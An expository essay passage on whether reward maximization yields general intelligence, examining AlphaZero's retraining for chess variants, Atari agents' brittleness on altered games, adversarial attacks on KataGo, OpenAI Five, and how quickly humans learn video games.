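*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends the way game programs acquire their skill. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving a single goal, maximizing reward, and argues that even a simple goal will demand general intelligence if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to choose hiding places and memory to find them again. Even an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

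Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as their evidence from games. Go researchers used to work separately on skills such as openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned them all together from one reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues accept that Go is a simple environment. They argue that AlphaZero's ability is narrow because winning at Go requires nothing broader, and that a similar learner in a world like ours would have to become much more versatile.

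A reward-maximizing agent would also have to learn quickly. A fruit-eating animal encounters new trees every day, may be injured or face a drought, and goes hungry if it adapts too slowly. Reward would therefore produce efficient learning along with other abilities. But Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience their agents would need, which they say depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. If an agent became generally intelligent after a billion lifetimes of collecting pebbles, it would confirm their hypothesis, but Chollet could still call it a very poor learner.

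Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward, because an agent that has only ever seen one reward signal has no basis for adapting when that signal changes significantly. In a game that rewards collecting coins and avoiding enemies, an agent that sees only the combined score learns how to maximize that score. An agent that sees the two rewards separately can also learn how to avoid enemies when coins are worth nothing, so it can adapt almost at once if coins lose their value. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for learning and imitation, and that Go may have just one clear objective. Their criticism is about what happens when the goal changes, which success at a fixed game cannot show.

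TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) is harsher, saying that the thesis is so vague it is almost meaningless and that it is repeatedly asserted rather than supported with evidence. That is a little unfair, since Silver and colleagues cite results from board games, Atari games and robotics, though they admit that these tasks are far narrower than anything an animal faces. Course slides from McGill University describe their paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

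One of its four authors, Richard Sutton, had already made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that seventy years of AI research show that general methods which can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Massive search won in chess, and search and self-play won in Go twenty years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, machines become good at things by using a lot of computation, and it is odd to count that against them.

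AlphaZero, which used no human games, supports Sutton's argument much better than Deep Blue, which depended heavily on its builders' chess knowledge.

Sutton and Chollet are both unimpressed by a program that contains its designers' discoveries, and Sutton wants agents that can make discoveries themselves. Sutton warns against building in ideas about space, objects and other agents, which are three of the four kinds of core knowledge that ARC requires, but Chollet chose them to make the comparison with people fair. Their main disagreement is over self-play, which lets a faster computer gain more experience by playing more practice games. Chollet would say that the extra games add skill without adding intelligence, while Sutton would see a general method working as it should.

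The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has only moved to designing the networks, choosing the training methods and assembling the data. For example, people designed the structure of image-recognition networks to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks also thinks learning takes far too much data, since some systems use billions of examples where a person might need a handful. One network still mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks wants researchers to count everything that goes into a solution, including the human work and the energy. This does not refute Sutton, because the method that performs best in the end may also be the one that uses the most work and energy. But it does show that "general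 method" is a matter of degree, since even AlphaZero relied on people for the rules, the network and the search procedure.

### How two measures can disagree about the same systems

In a hypothetical test of ten games, two systems each get 100 rounds of practice per game. The prepared system has already played eight of the games a million times, while the quick system has played none of them.

| Invented values | Prepared system | Quick system |
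|---|---|---|
| Win rate at the eight practised games | 90% | 60% |
| Win rate at the two unfamiliar games | 10% | 60% |
| Average over all ten games | 74% | 60% |
| Rounds needed to reach 60% at an unfamiliar game | 10,000 | 100 |

The prepared system is ahead on breadth, 74% to 60%, when all games are weighted equally, but the quick system is far ahead on efficiency, since it learns an unfamiliar game with a hundredth of the practice.

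People who agree on every number in this table can still disagree about which system is more intelligent, but that part of the dispute is only about what the word means. The system's effects matter more in practice. A professional player loses just as badly to the prepared system however it was trained, so Morris and colleagues are right that its present impact depends on what it can do. Its future impact depends partly on how it learns because, as they say, a system that gains the ability to learn new skills may progress faster from then on.

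The most substantive disagreement is about predicting success at new tasks. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a set of special-purpose programs for IQ questions and be next to useless at anything else. Chollet makes much the same point about chess. Legg and Hutter's solution is to include every computable environment. In such a test, how a system reached its performance would not matter, because there would be no untested tasks left to predict. But any real test covers only a sample of tasks, and a single game is about as small as a sample can be. Whether a system was specially prepared for that sample affects how well its score predicts performance on other tasks.

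In the example, the better choice for future work depends on what share of the new games resemble the eight that the prepared system has practised. If the prepared system wins 90% of the time at similar games and 10% at the rest, it will do better overall than the quick system when similar games make up more than five-eighths of the new games, and worse when they make up less.

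## AlphaZero retrained for nine variants of chess

In 2020, DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play nine variants of chess. For each one, AlphaZero started again from random moves and played many millions of games against itself, although each variant changes only one main rule. A grandmaster can play any of the variants immediately. DeepMind wanted to study the variants and did not test how much less training would have been enough, so this comparison does not measure how efficiently AlphaZero learns.

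### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, and each improves the other. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth playing, and estimates the position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search then checks these guesses, running 800 simulations before each move in training. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and have had few visits. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search uses that value to update its running average for each move in the line.

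After 800 simulations, the number of visits to each move is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gave a knight sacrifice only 2%, but the positions after it kept turning out well, so 320 of the 800 simulations went that way. The search has raised the move from 2% to 40%. Once the game is over, training adjusts the network so that next time its guess will be closer to 40%, and its value for the position closer to the actual result. For each position, the adjustment reduces this quantity:

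> (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, p is the network's probabilities for the moves, and π is the search's. The last term stops the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games, which supply new targets.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours. It ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. The self-play games came from 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and 16 newer TPUs trained the network. The games alone used about 45,000 chip-hours, or five years on a single chip. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*,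 gives a total of 44 million chess games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the finished program won 155 and lost 6.

The search uses an exact copy of the rules to work out which positions can follow and when a game is over. If someone changes a rule in that copy, the search uses the new rule at once, but the network's evaluations still reflect only its past training.

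### Nine changes to the rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues looked for versions of chess that might be more interesting to play. Professional games often end in draws, and some finish before either player has gone beyond the moves they prepared at home. Testing a new rule used to require many people to play it for years. With AlphaZero, the researchers could see strong play in a new variant within a day or so. Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers and world champion from 2000 to 2007, judged the quality of the games.

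Each variant keeps the board, pieces and starting position of standard chess and changes one rule. The table gives White's average score in fast games, counting a draw as half a point, and the estimated values of a knight and a queen in pawns.

| Variant | Change | White's score | Knight | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | None | 51.8% | 3.05 | 9.5 |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 53.3% | 2.97 | 9.49 |
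| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 3.14 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 2.95 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate wins instead of drawing | 53.0% | 2.95 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 2.25 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 2.72 | 8.3 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can step backwards | 51.1% | 2.65 | 9.39 |
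| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can step sideways | 52.8% | 1.8 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 3.10 | 9.42 |

The researchers trained a separate network for a million steps on each variant and on classical chess. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later journal version of the study, confirms that every network started from random values and that the hardware was the same as in 2018. Neither version gives the number of games, but Tomašev and colleagues say that training used each self-play position 0.12 times on average. At that rate, a million steps of 4,096 positions each would need about 34 billion self-play positions, or well over 100 million games for each variant.

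The trained programs then played themselves, 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute. The researchers had no outside opponent to measure them against, so they had to assume all ten played about equally well. Kramnik's impression of the games supports this, but a variant that needed longer training could have ended up with a weaker program, and its draw rate would then be misleading.

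Torpedo, semi-torpedo, no-castling and stalemate=win were less drawish than classical chess. According to the journal version, the probability of this is at least 99.9% for each variant in the fast games and at least 87% in the slow ones. Some effects are small. Counting stalemate as a win, an old proposal for livelier chess, reduced draws by 2.4% in the fast games and 0.8% in the slow ones. Every variant had more draws when the programs had more time, which suggests that perfect play might lead to a draw in all of them.

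The researchers estimated the value of each piece by fitting a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. For classical chess, the formula gives values close to those beginners learn. In torpedo chess, a rook is worth 3.6 pawns, compared with 5.6 in classical chess, because pawns reach the far side so quickly. A pawn promoted by a two-square move in 29% of the fast torpedo games. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is normally a bad exchange.

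The rule changes also affected openings. When pawns can move only one square at a time, players have fewer legal moves, but AlphaZero's network rated about 30,000 times as many openings plausible as in classical chess, because no single line was clearly best. In pawn-sideways chess, White won every game in a small sample of slow games that began with the Chigorin Defence, which is only slightly inferior for Black in classical chess.

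### Chess without castling

Castling moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts that rook on the king's other side. In one move, the king gets away from the centre and the rook comes into play. Nearly every standard opening relies on castling.

In classical chess, when White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, a solid line that Kramnik used against Kasparov in their world championship match in 2000. White's main reply is to castle, so without castling the line disappears, and nothing as reliable replaces it. The researchers estimate that the number of plausible continuations over the next twenty moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately, rises from 20 billion to 810 billion.

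Without castling, the king has to walk to shelter. In one of AlphaZero's main lines, White steps sideways with the king on move 8, advances the pawn in front of the rook on move 10 and brings the king to its final square on move 18. In other games, the rook comes out along the edge of the board. Kramnik noticed that because both kings stay exposed for longer, attacking chances matter more than in ordinary chess, and both sides often attack at the same time. He had expected White to have a larger advantage, and AlphaZero's games confirmed this, but in the slow games White's score rose only from 50.8% in ordinary chess to 51.3%.

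Kramnik also points out that late middlegames and endgames are the same in no-castling chess as in classical chess. A network trained on classical chess could already have played them, but the new network had to learn them from scratch, along with basic facts such as a queen being worth more than a knight. Giving every network the same training from scratch made the variants easier to compare, but it means the total training for no-castling chess includes the training needed to learn classical chess.

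### What an old network might do with new rules

One could test how far AlphaZero's skill carries over to a variant by giving the search the new rules and letting it play with the network trained on classical chess. Tomašev and colleagues report no such games. The old network's performance would probably depend on the variant, and some details of the system suggest where it would play poorly.

No-castling chess would be fairly easy for an AlphaZero network trained on classical chess. The network's inputs include markers for whether each side may still castle, so a no-castling game would look like a normal game in which both players had lost that right before the first move. That would be unusual so early in a game, but the network would have trained on many later positions in which neither side could castle.

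The researchers compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to opening moves. Their figures imply that the classical network gave a typical move chosen by the no-castling network about half the probability that the no-castling network gave it. The ratio was almost 90% for the variant in which stalemate wins, and a little over a third for the one in which pawns move only one square. Part of the gap arises because the classical network assigns some probability to moves that are illegal in the variant, which AlphaZero discards automatically. The rest reflects a moderately worse first guess, which the search could partly correct.

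Torpedo chess would be harder. The format, which is an obstacle between chess and Go, would not be one here, because the network has an output for every queen-like move from every square, including a two-square pawn move. But it would never have learned when to use the new moves, and it would undervalue pawns. The search would detect a pawn about to promote, but not one whose promotion was further ahead than the search could reach.

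Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) conceded in *AlphaZero* that highly skilled systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks". Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested this in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, using mazes instead of chess. They trained an AlphaZero-style system on an 8 × 8 grid crossed by two walls, one with a gap on the left and the other with a gap on the right, then swapped the gaps' sides. Standard AlphaZero failed in the new maze, even though its search had an accurate map and ran a fairly large number of simulations. The network still gave high values to the squares near the old gap, so the search kept running into the wall there.

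Tamassia and Böhmer then changed the search without changing the network. The new search kept its calculations from one move to the next, always followed the most promising line, and never revisited a square within that line. It solved the swapped maze with few simulations. Preventing repeats mattered most, and without it performance fell to nearly zero. Failure after a change therefore does not prove that the network's knowledge is useless, because the search may be using it poorly. The result may not carry over to chess, where a player cannot stand still against a wall and an opponent punishes wasted moves. Moving the gaps in a maze is also more like creating a new level than changing the rules.

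The nearest evidence for chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. This evidence is informal, but it involves old networks playing unfamiliar positions. Chess960 shuffles the back-rank pieces into one of 960 arrangements and adapts castling to fit. In November 2020 Nay Lin Tun reported in a forum post, *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, that Leela was the only program without a loss in a Chess960 tournament. One of Leela's developers said that its network had received little or no training for Chess960 and was "clueless" about the details of castling.

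Others on the forum were less impressed, because some of Leela's rivals had not trained for Chess960 either, and Leela had drawn all six games against Ethereal, a program it normally beat easily. One poster said that older versions of Leela had lost more than 50 points in Chess960 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player who loses 50 points would score about 43% against a formerly equal opponent.

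The losses seem to grow as positions become less like chess. A contributor to *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines* (2018) put Leela about 100 points behind traditional programs in positions far from normal chess, and was surprised that it was not worse. In one test, Leela played White with seven knights in place of the usual pieces. The Leela Chess Zero blog post *cccc leela komodo event for 3rd place* (2018) called Leela's play absolutely terrible, and Leela gave away knights for pawns. This evidence concerns strange starting positions more than new rules, but it is consistent with a network losing a little strength in games close to chess and a great deal in distant ones.

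### How people cope with a changed game

Grandmasters have played no-castling chess without anything like AlphaZero's retraining. Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match of the variant in London in December 2019, and a tournament followed in Chennai a month later. The players could still use what they knew about tactics, endgames and the value of the pieces, but they had to improvise in the opening because there was no body of theory to study.

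Habits from ordinary chess seem to have hurt human players under the new rule. Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to check a fast game from Chennai between Arjun Kalyan and D. Gukesh. On move 4 White brought out a knight to its most natural square. AlphaZero's analysis favoured keeping that square free for a pawn, which could help shelter the king. Both players then misjudged when to move their kings to safety. By move 13 AlphaZero evaluated White's position as winning, but White lost most of the advantage on the next move. AlphaZero would also find mistakes in the same players' ordinary fast games, so we can't tell how much strength they lost to the new rule without counting the mistakes in both kinds of game. In Chennai 89% of the games had a winner, but this is weak evidence because they were played at high speed.

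People can also play Chess960 at once, but the change may weaken them more than it weakens programs. *Chess960 Superhumans!*, an article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, reports a strong player's impression that the gap between people and programs is even wider in Chess960 than in normal chess. The author spends a few minutes studying each new starting arrangement for familiar plans, such as a good diagonal for a bishop. In the game discussed, a lesser-known program played opening moves that the author would probably not have considered, and they turned out to be sound.

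Psychologists have measured similar effects in experts. Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch had bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, made little difference. But when they changed the rule for who leads the next round, experts' play got worse by more than novices' did, because more of their skill depended on the old rule. In chess, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet compared players who specialize in different openings. On problems from their own opening, the players did about as well as people a standard deviation stronger. So human skill is less general than Chollet's argument about chess players might suggest, though none of these experts had to relearn the game.

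No one seems to have made a matched comparison of how quickly people and AlphaZero adapt to a rule change. It would require human players and a program of known strength in ordinary chess, the same rule change for both, and a count of the games each took to regain that strength. Chollet's test with secret variants is similar but also keeps developers from preparing. The existing evidence strongly suggests that people need far fewer games to play a variant competently. It is less clear whether they need fewer to return to their old level, because Kramnik thinks it would take decades, even with computer help, to develop the openings of no-castling chess as fully as those of ordinary chess.

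### Training without starting again

Developers can avoid training from scratch for every rule change, for example by transferring a trained network to the new game and continuing to train it there. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) describes a method for doing this. The main difficulty is matching the moves of the old game to those of the new one. In most of the nine chess variants, the moves would match almost perfectly.

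KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned many versions of Go at once. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how KataGo's training randomly varied the rules. Some games counted only surrounded territory, and others also counted stones. The rules on repeating a position and capturing one's own stones also varied, as did the points that White gets for moving second. KataGo doesn't need a new network to switch between these rule sets, just as a person who switches has little to relearn.

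*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, surpassed an earlier replication of AlphaZero's approach that had used thousands of them for two weeks. Wu, who created KataGo, puts the overall saving in computation at a factor of 50 over comparable methods. Much of this came from general improvements to training and some from techniques specific to Go. The figures don't show how much computation it took to vary the rules, but the variety clearly did not make training impractical. The developers chose the rules in advance, so a rule they had not thought of would still be new to KataGo. The unusual style of play that attackers later used to beat it was also new to it.

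While OpenAI Five, the program that played Dota 2, was training, its developers kept altering it, and the game itself received updates. Restarting training after each change would have discarded months of progress, so the developers created a set of techniques, which they called surgery, that let training resume with little loss of skill. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they used surgery about once every two weeks over ten months, or roughly twenty times.

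Carrying skill across changes meant that the developers had to run the early stages of training only once, but the project still used thousands of graphics processors over those months. In April 2019 the resulting program beat the reigning world champions. Because practice resumed after every change, the win is weak evidence of how well the program would have played an updated game without further training.

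## Game agents tested on altered games and unfamiliar opponents

When researchers change a game and give a trained program no chance to practise the new version, its skill often collapses. The same can happen under the normal rules if an opponent plays in an unfamiliar way. These failures suggest that a high score can depend on narrow features of the training. To judge what they show about intelligence, we also need to know whether people cope better and whether broader training would have prevented the failures.

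### Early tests with Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method, on a standard version of the game and tested it on altered layouts. A3C averaged 0.6 points a game with the paddle moved up a few pixels, and 9.6 with a wall in the middle of the screen.

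"Schema Networks" gives no score for A3C on the standard game, so we don't know how much the changes hurt its score. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies used, and may have played the standard game badly too. The paper does show that the altered games were playable. Its own program, also called Schema Networks, scored 36.3 on the standard game, 41.4 with the moved paddle and 35.2 with the wall.

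Schema Networks learned small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and used them to plan. These rules still applied when the paddle was moved, so the program needed only a new plan. It also had the advantage of receiving a description of the objects on the screen rather than a raw picture. When A3C received similar information, its score rose to 11.1 with the moved paddle but fell slightly, to 8.0, with the wall.

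### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a collection of over 220 variations of Atari games. They had no access to the games' source code, so their software overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. This can recolour a player, stop the traffic or remove an enemy. The team designed most of the variations to make a game easier, or no harder.

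Researchers used 32 variants of 17 games to test six reinforcement learning methods and several agents whose input marks the objects on the screen. All the agents had trained only on the original games, and most did so for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. For comparison, 128 people each learned one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played one variant for 15.

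People scored much higher on the variant in 11 of the 15 games and somewhat higher in two. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars but also raised the reward for a robbery. They fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the six methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

The table shows typical scores before and after the change for people and three of the methods. DQN is DeepMind's original method for Atari games, and PPO is a later, widely used method.

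| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's boxer recoloured | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
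| Breakout: paddle and ball recoloured | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Blüml and colleagues subtract what random play would earn from each player's scores, then compare the new scores with the player's earlier ones. A change of −100% means the player does no better than random play. The paper's figures imply that people lost about 37% in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, while the agents lost between 67% and 98%.

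An agent can lose much of its score on an altered game and still beat the people in the study, who were beginners. IMPALA lost about three-quarters of its score in Breakout and still scored seven times as much as they did. Some variants raised agents' scores. In StarGunner, DQN's score roughly quadrupled when the flying enemies stopped moving. But moving the shields in Space Invaders by just one pixel, a change people often cannot see, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, although PPO's rose slightly.

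### The shortcut in Pong

Pong is the clearest example of what an agent may have learned instead of the game. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. The scores in the table are the agent's points minus its opponent's, so 18 is an easy win and −15 is a heavy defeat.

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can position its own paddle by following the opponent's, without learning to follow the ball, and this can't be detected from its score. Researchers sometimes map which parts of the picture influence an agent's choices, but in Pong these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent seems to attend to the right things.

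In HackAtari's variant of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as it does in ordinary Pong, so a player who watches it has no reason to do worse. PPO won ordinary Pong by 18 points but lost the variant by 15. The winning margin fell only from 18 to 12 for a version of PPO that saw the game with the background masked out, and from 9 to 6 for IMPALA, so training on ordinary Pong does not always produce such a strong dependence on the opponent's paddle.

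### Why an easier game is a better test

Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions of their games. A poor result on a harder game is difficult to interpret, because the agent may have relied on a shortcut or may have learned the right things and still not be good enough. People also score lower on harder games. If an agent's score drops on an easier game, lack of ability cannot explain it. The team needed human players to check that the new game really was easier.

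The human comparison has two weaknesses. People always played the variant last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also learn while they played it, whereas the agents' networks were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much practice the agents would have needed to recover. But neither weakness explains why agents that had been winning easily at Pong lost the variant by 15 points.

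Agents can also score lower on an easier game for reasons other than a shortcut like the one in Pong. A recoloured boxer may produce a picture unlike any the network has processed before. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. The agents concentrated on fighting enemies, which is a legitimate way to score in the original game but earns nothing when there are no enemies. They had learned to collect points, which is what their training rewarded, while people probably assumed that the aim was to rescue the joey.

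Agents that received information about objects coped better with colour changes, but most changes to how a game works still made them perform much worse. The best of them, which use decision trees, lost about 20% of their performance overall.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go programs have failed in a similar way without any change to the rules. KataGo, an open-source program trained on varied rules of Go, is far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead, but had no access to the network's weights.

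The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The team blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour for each move on a good home computer.

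The attacker loses to amateur Go players, so its wins over KataGo come from exploiting a particular weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

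The comparison with human champions is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because nobody has searched them for weaknesses this thoroughly. The second attacker used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and no champion would play thousands of games without remembering any of them. But that memory is also an advantage people have. A champion who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's network stays the same between games, so the trick keeps working until someone retrains the network.

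### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer trained it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then almost stopped winning. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with a slightly different version of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. For the second, they trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The third used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups. The team therefore trained a program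 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defence. In these results, the defending program ran 65,536 simulations per move:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's continued training, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence and attack | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring attack. To a person, the variations look similar and are equally easy to answer, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in a KataGo network from December 2023. The network would needlessly give away two stones and then be unable to recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. That attacker won 91% of its games, though KataGo was using much less search.

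The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, the defender beat nearly every earlier attacker if the defender had enough search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move but only 4% when it ran 4,096.

### OpenAI Five against the public

Days after OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, beat the world champions, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative players could exploit it. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

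This record looks hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that players who were not champions soon learned to beat the program reliably. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had properly begun, as wins for the program. That explains very little of the difference, because the program still won 99.0% of the remaining games.

Both claims could be true, because they concern different opponents. The overall win rate depends on typical opponents, who had few chances to look for a weakness because the average team played little more than two games. The claim about reliable wins is about the few players who found one. KataGo would also have an excellent record against the general public, yet one strategy beats it nearly every time.

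The totals don't include how many games each winning team played, so they can't show whether any team had a reliable method. They do show that no such method spread widely in four days. Chollet called the program "very brittle", which seems too strong for this record, although a few teams may have found a serious weakness. The public had to play the restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so these matches tested the program against unfamiliar opponents but not on an altered game.

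### Whether more varied training is the answer

One explanation for these failures is that the programs trained on too little variety. The Atari agents had trained on only one version of each game, and KataGo had rarely played opponents that built such strange positions. If so, the brittleness should shrink as developers vary the training.

Some of the evidence supports this. KataGo learned to resist each attack once its training included that attack, and it did so with fairly little computation. OpenAI Five's developers randomized the heroes and their equipment during training and had the program play 20% of its games against older versions of itself. They considered this variety necessary for coping with human opponents, and the program's public record is consistent with that. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go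 program completely. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so faster ways of finding attacks would also make it easier to train a better defence.

But varied training only helps if the right things vary. A Pong agent trained with a thousand colour schemes could still rely on the opponent's paddle to tell where the ball was. KataGo had trained on different board sizes and rules but was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Even training on rings did not teach it to recognize every ring, which amateurs seem to do easily. Blüml and colleagues also cite research in which agents learned the wrong behaviour despite training on many computer-generated levels.

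A narrow training set cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO and IMPALA both trained on ordinary Pong but only PPO's performance collapsed when the opponent stood still. The method of learning and the form of the input therefore matter as well. Search also matters, at least in the altered maze that Tamassia and Böhmer's program solved without new training.

If developers have to train an agent on every new variant, they are only doing what Chollet calls buying skill, for a longer list of games. If training on some variants also helped an agent cope with variants it had never met, it would have produced real generalization. To find out, researchers would have to train agents on some of the HackAtari variants and test them on the rest. Blüml and colleagues recommend testing on variants kept out of training, and warn that developers may otherwise fit their agents to HackAtari's own list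 of changes.

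## Human prior knowledge and the speed of learning a video game

Before the HackAtari researchers changed a game, their human players had practiced it for about half an hour and most of the agents for 39 days. People may need so little practice because they are better at learning, or because they already know much of what a video game requires, such as what a key is for and that a long fall is dangerous. In the second case, their speed is weaker evidence of how well they learn.

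### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded people learning one of four Atari games they had never played. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, they needed at most 15 minutes to match DeepMind's human benchmark, a professional tester who had practised each game for two hours. Within a few minutes they also passed the score that an improved version of DQN had reached after 115 hours. The comparison with the tester somewhat overstates how well the novices did, because the researchers plotted each novice's best score so far, while the tester's score was an average.

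One of the four games was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, chose it as a challenge for AI because DQN had done so badly at it. DQN trained on Frostbite for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the tester, and still reached less than 10% of the tester's score. Later versions reached 83% and 96%. But after two hours of play, the version that eventually reached 83% was still below 3.5%, barely above the roughly 1.5% earned by random play. Two of the researchers tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average within 20 minutes.

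Tsividis and colleagues also tested what helps a beginner at Frostbite. In their first game, people who started without help averaged 356 points, those who had read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched a video of somebody else's game averaged 1,144. The video lasted less than a minute and a half and showed a player who was better than most of the other participants but not an expert. People who watched it might have copied what they saw, but the manual mostly explained what the objects do and what the goal is, so its readers had to work out their own moves. The researchers take this as a sign that people learn quickly by forming an idea of how a game works and planning with it.

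### Hiding what people know

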